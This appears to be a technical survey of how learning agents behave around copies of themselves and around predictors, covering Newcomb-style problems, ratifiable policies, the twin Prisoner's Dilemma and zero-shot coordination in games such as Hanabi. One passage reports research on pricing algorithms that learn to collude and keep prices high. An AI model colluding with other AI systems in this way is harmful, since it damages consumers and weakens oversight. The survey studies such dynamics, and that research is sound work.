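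Using proofs instead of probabilities can make matters worse. Suppose the agent takes the \$5 if it can prove statement P: "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". Otherwise it takes the \$10. If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the \$5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the \$5, and searching longer doesn't correct the error.

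A natural remedy is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about its action. The probabilities are then defined, but they may not be sensible. Suppose an agent is almost sure to take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly, because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. An agent that is almost sure to cooperate with its copy makes the opposite error and overvalues the unlikely action. A cosmic ray would probably hit only one of the two machines, so the agent expects its copy to cooperate while it defects, and values defecting at nearly 5. Wyeth's agent never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, but he leaves open what happens when the probability is very close to zero.

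Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action at random and observes the result. If it cannot predict when it will explore, it eventually learns what each action leads to. But exploration can break the correlation between the agent's actions and its copy's. Suppose two copies normally cooperate and each independently defects in 5% of rounds. When an agent defects, its copy still cooperates 95% of the time, so the agent earns 4.8 on average. In the other rounds it earns 2.85. These averages are accurate for unpredictable defection, but if the agent adopted defection as its policy, its copy would too, and each would earn about 1. The averages would be a better guide if both copies drew their random numbers from the same seed, because they would then explore in the same rounds.

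Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem with a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. The employer may neither predict nor punish a rare, random theft, but a guard with a policy of stealing would lose the job. The theory of trial-and-error learning covers how independent exploration affects agents that learn from average rewards.

### Logical control

Demski and Garrabrant mention a third position, in which an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies. Its decision determines what the program outputs, and therefore what every instance with the same history does. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent cooperates because it gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If it is unsure whether it faces a copy, it uses the same threshold as the evidential agent. But it pets the kitten, since no program's output determines whether the agent is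 infected.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision rules by how much utility they earn. Causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem. Logical control could do well in both, but it lacks a definition. To evaluate defecting, the agent has to suppose that a deterministic program outputs something it does not output, which is logically impossible, and reasoning from that supposition leads back to the five-and-ten problem. Causal graphs of the kind Everitt and colleagues use omit the link between copies because it is logical, not causal. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is one attempt to represent that link.

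A related proposal, updateless decision theory, has the agent follow the plan its earlier self would have committed to. This lets copies cooperate even if one has seen the other's move, but it requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues wrote that no one had yet explicitly formalised the theory. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues left out the policy-evidential rule and functional decision theory, a later proposal of the same type as updateless decision theory, because both are hard to formalise in their setting.

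It is also unclear how much control an agent has over another that is similar but not identical. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that control should fall sharply as the logical correlation weakens, but they ask how this would work and give no formula. Suppose a fine-tuned model matches the original's choices 80% of the time. An evidential agent cooperates with it, because 80% is above the threshold of 5/7. An agent that relies on logical control also has to know how many of those matches come from reasoning the two models share, and nobody has defined how to count them.

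## What trial-and-error learning does when copies or predictors are present

Most trained agents have no explicit decision theory and no hypotheses about copies. They try actions, record the rewards, and gradually favour those that have earned the most reward. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that this rule leads to evidential decision theory when an agent applies it to a series of similar Newcomb-like problems. The agent comes to favour one-boxing because it has paid more on average than two-boxing, whether or not the agent's choice caused the money to be there.

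Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found this with SARSA, a standard learning algorithm. They simulated an underwater robot deciding whether to repair a leaking oil well while another agent faced the same choice at a second leak. The other agent's choice matched the robot's with a fixed probability. Over 10,000 rounds, the robot learned to repair the leak when that probability was well above 0.75 and to leave it when the probability was well below 0.75. Near 0.75 it chose at random. The evidential agent's threshold is also 0.75, because the payoffs were a rescaling of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

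The robot learned this because the other agent's choice depended on the action the robot actually took. Learning goes differently with a predictor that has read the agent's program but can't foresee its random draws, because that predictor knows only how probable each action is.

### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models this situation as a Newcomblike decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, so the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$ is $R(s,a,s',\pi)$.

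Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Once other drivers know that a company's cars are timid, they cut in front of them more often. A company that chose between a careful and an aggressive driving style by coin toss each morning would not discover this, because the other drivers couldn't tell which style the car was using that day.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5. The opaque box holds 10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. One-boxing therefore earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

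$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy always takes one box, even though two-boxing earns 5 more at every $p$.

If the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, the reward depends only on the action, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner then takes one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions while anyone with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

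Even an evidential agent would take both boxes in their version if it were certain of its own policy. The prediction depends only on the policy, so the agent would learn nothing more about the prediction from its action.

### What a value learner can settle on

A value-based learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward it will get by taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this kind, updates the estimate after each step:

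$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the estimate is 4, the reward is 10, the episode then ends and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner tries another with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. A lower "temperature" $\beta$ makes it favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly.

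Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. If the limiting policy sometimes took a worse action, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would stop taking that action, so this could not have been the limiting policy. The proof assumes that exploration fades but the learner still tries every action infinitely often, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The second assumption holds for Q-learning and SARSA with suitable learning rates if the environment responds continuously to the policy.

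Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. A value learner that settles on it earns 5, although another policy would earn 10.

The result depends on continued exploration. If the learner eventually stops trying some actions, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that happened to favour one-boxing early and then stopped exploring could therefore keep the better policy.

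They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the policy. Holding the environment's response to a policy fixed leaves an ordinary decision process with its own best policies. By a fixed-point theorem, some policy is among the best for the environment it brings about. Nash equilibria exist for a similar reason. In a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

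### A predictor that punishes the predicted action

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him.

If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $q$, Aleppo is worth $10(1-q)$ and Damascus is worth $10q$. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also optimal and earns 5 on average. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner can't adopt this policy because it always strongly favours one city. While the learner favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so the learner's estimate for Damascus falls until it switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. With 5% exploration, the learner earns 0.95 on average.

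A softmax learner can randomise evenly between actions, because it gives equal probabilities to actions with equal estimated values. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

Lowering the softmax temperature slowly doesn't always make a learner converge to a ratifiable policy. In one problem with three actions, the only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Near that policy, whichever action the learner chooses slightly more often also gives slightly more reward, so the learner moves away from the policy. There is a proof that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to it.

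They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner, as a copy with its own random draws would. When the learner mostly plays rock, paper looks best. Once it switches to paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again. In simulations of an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner, these cycles grew longer and longer.

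A learner does better in this game if it fails to converge. The only ratifiable policy mixes the three moves evenly and earns −3 on average. A learner with 1% exploration that keeps changing its favourite move earns about −0.09, because its opponent changes too and the two nearly always draw.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as a learning problem

Suppose a learner and its copy each cooperate with probability $p$, using their own random draws. As before, cooperating earns $3p$ on average, defecting earns $1 + 4p$, and the policy as a whole earns $1 + 3p - p^2$.

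| Probability of cooperating | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The average payoff increases with $p$ up to $p = 1$. But defecting yields $1+p$ more than cooperating at every $p$, so mutual defection is the only ratifiable policy. A value learner that converges therefore defects and gets a payoff of 1.

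Policy gradient methods work differently. They adjust the policy's parameters directly, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Bell and colleagues left these methods for future work, but this game is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the copy cooperate with probability $p'$. The agent's expected payoff is

$$J(p,p') = 3pp' + 5(1-p)p' + (1-p)(1-p').$$

Changing only $p$ gives a slope of $-(1+p')$, so the agent should cooperate less. Changing only $p'$ gives a slope of $4-p$, because the agent gains when its copy cooperates more. Since the copies share a policy, $p$ and $p'$ change together, and the total slope is

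$$-(1+p) + (4-p) = 3 - 2p,$$

which is positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1.

A standard implementation credits the agent's reward only to the agent's own action, so it uses the first slope. From $p = 0.5$, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers $p$ to 0.35, and the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.93. If the programmer also credits the reward to the copy's action, one step with the same learning rate raises $p$ to 0.7 and the payoff to 2.61, and repeated steps lead to full cooperation.

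Rewarding each copy with the sum of both payoffs has the same effect. Cooperating then earns $5+p$ and defecting earns $2+3p$. Cooperating is better by $3-2p$, so even a value learner cooperates. In the experiments by Meyer and colleagues, SARSA defected when each robot received only its own payoff and cooperated when both received the total.

Sharing random draws also changes the outcome. Copies with the same seed and the same history explore in the same rounds, so each earns 3 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect. A value learner therefore learns to cooperate, because cooperating earns 2 more than defecting.

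Partial sharing gives a familiar threshold. Suppose the copies use the same draw in a fraction $s$ of rounds and independent draws in the rest. Cooperating has the higher average payoff when

$$s > \frac{1+p}{3+p}.$$

This is the evidential agent's threshold for cooperating with a possible copy, except that shared draws replace certainty about the copy and $p$ replaces the stranger's chance of cooperating. When $s$ is above 1/2, the learner favours cooperation at every $p$, and when $s$ is below 1/3, it favours defection. Between these values, the only ratifiable policy is a mixture, which at $s = 0.4$ cooperates a third of the time.

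| How the agent learns | Advantage of cooperating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action values, own reward, independent draws | $-(1+p)$ | Defects |
| Policy gradient, credit for its own action only | $-(1+p)$ | Defects |
| Policy gradient, credit for both actions | $3-2p$ | Cooperates |
| Action values, total reward of both copies | $3-2p$ | Cooperates |
| Action values, own reward, shared draws | $2$ | Cooperates |

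The outcome therefore depends on how the programmer assigns credit, whose reward the agent receives and where the random numbers come from. None of these learners has any belief about whether the other player is a copy.

### Copies that learn separately

These calculations assume that both copies always have the same policy. Two instances that start out identical soon have different estimates if each learns from its own experience. Economists study this case because firms may use learning algorithms to set prices, and the algorithms might learn to keep prices high.

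In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners without memory of earlier rounds played a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas. For some payoffs they reliably learned to defect, but for others they moved between cooperation and defection in irregular cycles. Such cycles can occur partly because an agent updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. While both agents defect, their estimates for defecting fall towards the low payoff of mutual defection, and their estimates for cooperating stay almost unchanged. Once the estimates for defecting are the lower ones, both agents return to cooperating, until an exploratory defection earns a high payoff and starts the cycle again.

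This cooperation may not last. The theory in the 2022 paper predicts more cooperation as exploration becomes rarer. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) argues that the theory relies on an approximation that requires a vanishingly small learning rate. In its simulations, Q-learners with very little exploration eventually reached mutual defection for a wide range of payoffs. The dispute is about how slowly the learners correct their estimates, and neither explanation requires an agent to recognise its partner.

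Cooperation has a firmer basis in the repeated game, where an agent's move can depend on the previous round. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn to cooperate, and reports similar results for deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the values. But future rewards can also support cooperation between unrelated agents, so these results are not evidence that the learners recognise copies.

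### Environments that run a clone of the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, go further than Newcomblike decision processes. Their extended environments can run clones of the agent on histories that never happened and base the real agent's reward on what the clones do. The clones leave the real agent unchanged. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments, so they propose average performance as a measure of self-reflection:

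$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

The sum covers all computable extended environments whose total rewards stay within fixed bounds, and simpler environments get more weight, as in AIXI's prior. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment can still have different scores, because a clone may face a history in which it has just taken an action that neither agent would ever take, and the agents may differ in what they would do next.

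The measure is uncomputable, so in practice experimenters have to use a set of examples. The published library includes these:

| Environment | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| IgnoreRewards | Acting as the agent would have if all past rewards had been zero |
| SelfRecognition | Judging statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" |
| ReverseHistory | Acting as the agent would if its history had run backwards |
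| IncentivizeLearningRate | Acting as a clone with half the agent's learning rate would |
| FalseMemories | Acting as if extra events had come before the real history |

In another environment, TemptingButton, the agent sees a button on a quarter of the turns. It gets 1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, its action doesn't affect its reward. The environment checks whether a clone of the agent would push a button if there were one, and gives the agent −1 if it would and 1 if not. An agent that pushes with probability $p$ averages $0.5 - p$ per turn, so it does best by never pushing.

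Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each. DQN is a form of deep Q-learning, while A2C and PPO are policy gradient methods. The last column comes from the formula $0.5-p$.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that decided whether to push each button by tossing a coin, which would average 0. The ratifiability theorem explains why a value learner does badly here. When there is a button, pushing it gives 2 more reward than leaving it and doesn't reduce later rewards, so never pushing is not ratifiable. PPO scored better but still pushed most of the time.

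Alexander and colleagues say that an agent that didn't examine its own hypothetical behaviour would apparently have no way to discover why it loses reward on turns without a button. But it may not need to know why, or even that the environment is running a clone, to find the best policy. It could push every button for 1,000 turns, push none for the next 1,000, and compare its average rewards, about −0.5 and 0.5. A good score in one of these environments is therefore weak evidence of self-reflection.

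They also tested a modification called the reality check. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken all the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would, and otherwise it repeats its first action forever. The real agent's history always passes the check, so the modification never changes its behaviour in an ordinary environment. It changes only what a clone does when the environment gives it a history containing actions the agent would not have taken.

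The researchers combined two of their environments, IgnoreRewards and IncentivizeLearningRate, with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations.

The improvement in IgnoreRewards occurs because the check makes the environment's clone of the agent predictable. The environment trains the clone on the agent's real actions, but with every reward set to zero. Eventually the agent takes an action that the clone would not have taken, and the clone freezes. From then on, the agent earns the reward by repeating its first action, which any Q-learner can learn to do. The check compares a history with the agent's own policy, which is a limited form of self-recognition, but the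 designers built it in. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct environments that punish freezing, and that the effect on the overall measure depends on the choice of universal computer.

### Comparing whole policies

The trial with 1,000 turns of each policy succeeds where action values fail because it compares policies instead of actions. Suppose a learner in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates 40% of the time in one batch of games and 60% in the next, and its copy makes the same change. Its average payoff would rise from about 2.04 to 2.44, which would give it good reason to cooperate even more often.

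Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, makes the same distinction under other names. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, which amounts to being ratifiable. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment has responded, and can earn more than any stable policy.

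The usual method is repeated retraining, in which the designer deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, deploys that one, and so on. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the first retraining already produces defection. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work aimed only at stable policies, and proposes an algorithm for finding the optimal one. Policy gradients alone don't solve the problem. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) proved that several agents, each following their own gradient, approach a stable equilibrium in a certain class of games.

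Infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case, can also evaluate whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version in May 2026 and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held \$1 and the opaque box \$10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ read the agent's policy, which took one box with probability $p$, and predicted one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)$. The expected payoff was therefore

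$$10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha-1) + 1 - \alpha\bigr] + (1-p).$$

Each unit of $p$ adds $20\alpha - 11$ to the policy's value, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55. At every accuracy tested, the agent calculated the value of each candidate policy and chose the best one.

This result is about planning. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also did not need to plan for the worst case, because the predictor's random errors were the only part of the problem it did not know. An ordinary agent that compared the expected payoffs of the same policies would have made the same choices.

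The agent did learn in another experiment, which had no predictor. It chose between two slot-machine arms, and in risky worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median loss of 39.6 compared with the best policy, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. None of the experiments required an agent to learn that its environment was responding to its policy.

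### When an overseer assigns the reward

So far the reward has come directly from the game, but a person or another program may assign it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. The score is the overseer's estimate of how good the outcome is for the designer. The agent and the overseer may each use causal or evidential reasoning, and they may disagree.

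Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money before giving a score, the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. A causal agent takes both boxes, and an evidential agent takes one.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choice. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its action causes the score. A causal overseer holds the probability of the million fixed, so it always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, and both kinds of agent take both boxes. After seeing an agent take one box, a causal overseer would agree that the agent is probably richer, but it has to give that choice the lower score to get the behaviour it considers rational.

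Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. They exclude purely logical connections between copies, although he expects the results to carry over. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if an overseer always gives a trial-and-error learner 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the copy does, even a value learner with independent random draws will cooperate.

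A designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail should therefore have the overseer score each action before learning anything new about the outcome. Oesterheld notes that such scores are less accurate and may slow down learning. If the overseer considers both the action and the outcome, the designer has to make sure the agent and the overseer use the same decision theory.

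## Coordinating with a symmetric counterpart

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting. Two agents that share a single reward have no such conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. A game may have several equally good joint plans, and each agent has to guess which one the other will follow. For example, two robots heading towards each other can avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right.

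Programmers usually train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. Training strengthens, in both agents, whichever of the equally good plans happens to succeed early, so the pair settles on an arbitrary convention. An agent trained with the same code but a different random seed may have settled on a different one. Researchers therefore report both a self-play score, which an agent earns with its training partner, and a cross-play score, which it earns with partners from other training runs. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well in cross-play without any practice together.

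### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if both pull the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. They can't talk and have no shared names for the levers.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and earns 1 with its training partner. Two agents from separate runs choose the same one of these levers with probability 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 by choosing the odd lever, which is the only one they can both single out. Self-play agents never choose it, because a better lever is always available in training. For agents from separate runs, the odd lever would be the best choice even if it paid only 0.12.

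An agent that knew its partner was an exact copy could pull its favourite lever and earn 1, since the copy has the same favourite. If the partner is a stranger who pulls the odd lever, pulling its favourite earns the agent nothing. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy would choose should therefore pull its favourite only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner is a copy.

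### Symmetries and other-play

To find the odd lever, a learning algorithm needs some way of representing that the other nine are interchangeable. Consider a cooperative game in which each agent sees only its own observations. Let $P$ be the probability of the next state $s'$ given the state $s$ and the agents' joint action $a$, let $O$ be the probability of the observations $o$, and let $R$ be the shared reward. A symmetry $\phi$ is a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves all three unchanged:

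$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s),\phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s,a), \quad O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s),\phi(a)) = O(o \mid s,a), \quad R(\phi(s),\phi(a)) = R(s,a).$$

Applying $\phi$ to a policy gives a policy that behaves the same way under the new labels. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways of reordering the nine levers with a reward of 1, all of which leave the odd lever in place.

Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected return when the two players follow $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play maximises $J$ directly. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises the expected return when a random symmetry relabels the partner's policy:

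$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries. If both players' policy is to pull lever 3, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy is worth 1/9. Pulling the odd lever is worth 0.9 under every relabelling.

The programmer keeps the ordinary learning algorithm but gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. In a card game, one agent's blue cards may look red to the other. A convention such as "a blue hint means play your first card" then fails during training, so the agents don't learn it.

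### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Reordering the colours doesn't change the game, which gives 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds, and paired them with one another. The base algorithm was the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for Hanabi. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

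| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The base agents played very well with their training partners and very badly with anyone else. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed most such failures with almost no loss in self-play scores. But the extra task alone, which doesn't use symmetry, raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did. Hu and colleagues think the task helps because it encourages agents to act on what they can infer about the cards.

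Agents trained with other-play can still learn some conventions. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are reordered.

Other-play also helped agents cooperate with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

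### Ties between equally good policies

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best learning rule that two designers could agree on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that other-play has only one best policy. To check the argument, Treutlein and colleagues defined the label-free coordination game, in which the players are the designers. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled version of the same problem, trains a full team on it with a learning algorithm, and keeps one agent from the team. The chosen agents then play together on the original problem, and every designer receives the reward they earn as a team. The paper's definition of symmetry also allows agents to swap places.

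Other-play can fail in this game, as a version with two levers and two rounds shows. In each round, the agents score 1 if they pull the same lever and -1 if they don't. They see each other's choice after the first round. Neither lever stands out at first, so the agents have to choose at random, and they match half the time. If they don't match, their positions are still mirror images. They would mismatch again if both repeated their choice or both switched, so they have to choose at random again.

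If the agents match in the first round, they can coordinate in the second by both repeating the lever that worked or both switching to the other one. Each plan has an expected return of 1/2 and is a best policy under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they are certain to fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and the expected return falls to −1/2. If half of all training runs produce each plan, the average return in cross-play is 0.

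Adding a third lever makes the problem easier. If both agents pull the same lever first, switching would require choosing between two unused levers, so repeating is the only plan both can single out. If they pull different levers, exactly one remains unused, and both can choose it.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed other-play by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies by other-play, scores each in a way that doesn't depend on labels, and keeps the highest-scoring one. To compute the scores, the designer rewrites every history in a standard form, so that "left, left" and "right, right" become the same sequence. A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each history into a number, and a policy's score is the average of these numbers over the histories it produces. If all the designers use the same network, they all prefer the same plan. Treutlein and colleagues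 proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal for label-free coordination, and cross-play returns came close to the optimum in both of their test games.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their formal problem misses the purpose of zero-shot coordination. Designers who can agree on a network's random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the problem was supposed to exclude. "Repeat what worked" is a more natural way to break the tie, but some games have no natural choice. In their second test game, the two agents have slightly different jobs, so symmetry no longer prevents a plan such as "if we fail to match, agent 1 switches", but "agent 2 switches" is just as good. They think sensible strangers would randomise here, but an optimal algorithm for the label-free problem never learns to do so, because randomising would reduce its reward.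 They suggest letting designers share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that nobody has drawn a precise line between an idea and an implementation detail.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much such details matter. They built 22 implementations of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying the network and the training settings, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that such details matter little for other-play in Yokai, but the same team wrote every version, and versions by independent programmers would probably differ in more ways.

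### When nobody supplies the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A programmer can see that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but may overlook less obvious symmetries or have no description of the game to inspect.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, studied how hard it is to find symmetries in a game given as a complete table of payoffs. Deciding whether a game has any symmetry other than leaving everything in place is as hard as deciding the same for a network of points and links, a problem that had no known polynomial-time algorithm. To turn a network into a two-player game, they make each point an action and set the payoffs according to whether the two chosen points are identical, linked or unlinked. The game then has the same symmetries as the network. Finding symmetries becomes easy if each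 player has only a few actions, or if the search is limited to symmetries that swap players without relabelling their actions.

Relying on exact symmetry can also lead to a poor choice when payoffs differ slightly. Suppose three colours pay 12 and red pays 10, so that two strangers should choose red. If the three payoffs become 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the colours are no longer symmetric, and other-play chooses the one that pays 12.1. But if the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, they may disagree about which colour pays most, and red is again the safer choice. Tewolde and colleagues leave approximate symmetries to future work.

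Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, avoid analysing the game's rules. They look for relabellings that turn good policies into other good policies:

$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi)\in\Pi^{*}\ \text{for every}\ \pi\in\Pi^{*}\},$$

where $\Pi^{*}$ contains the best self-play policies that still try every action with some probability. This set includes all the game's true symmetries, and may include more. For example, two conventions may lead through different states but earn the same total. Swapping them changes the course of the game, so it isn't a true symmetry, but it preserves the return.

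Each agent learns its own list of relabellings. It trains several policies by self-play and freezes them. It then picks two actions to swap and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well. It repeats this for other pairs of actions, then uses the relabellings that work best in other-play. The method can't resolve the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns one into the other.

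A still simpler approach is to increase the entropy bonus, a small reward that many learning algorithms give for randomness in the agent's choices. This does not require finding the game's symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action, which recovers much of the performance lost to the added randomness.

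| Training for two-player Hanabi | Study | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Muglich and colleagues | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play, 120 known symmetries | Muglich and colleagues | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play, 11 learned symmetries | Muglich and colleagues | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Standard, entropy bonus 0.01 | Forkel and colleagues | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Standard, entropy bonus 0.05 | Forkel and colleagues | 24.48 | 24.45 |

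Scores can be compared only within each study. In the first study, eleven learned relabellings did far better than all 120 true symmetries, so most of the failures between agents that had not trained together can't have come from colours. In the second study, raising one standard setting nearly closed the gap.

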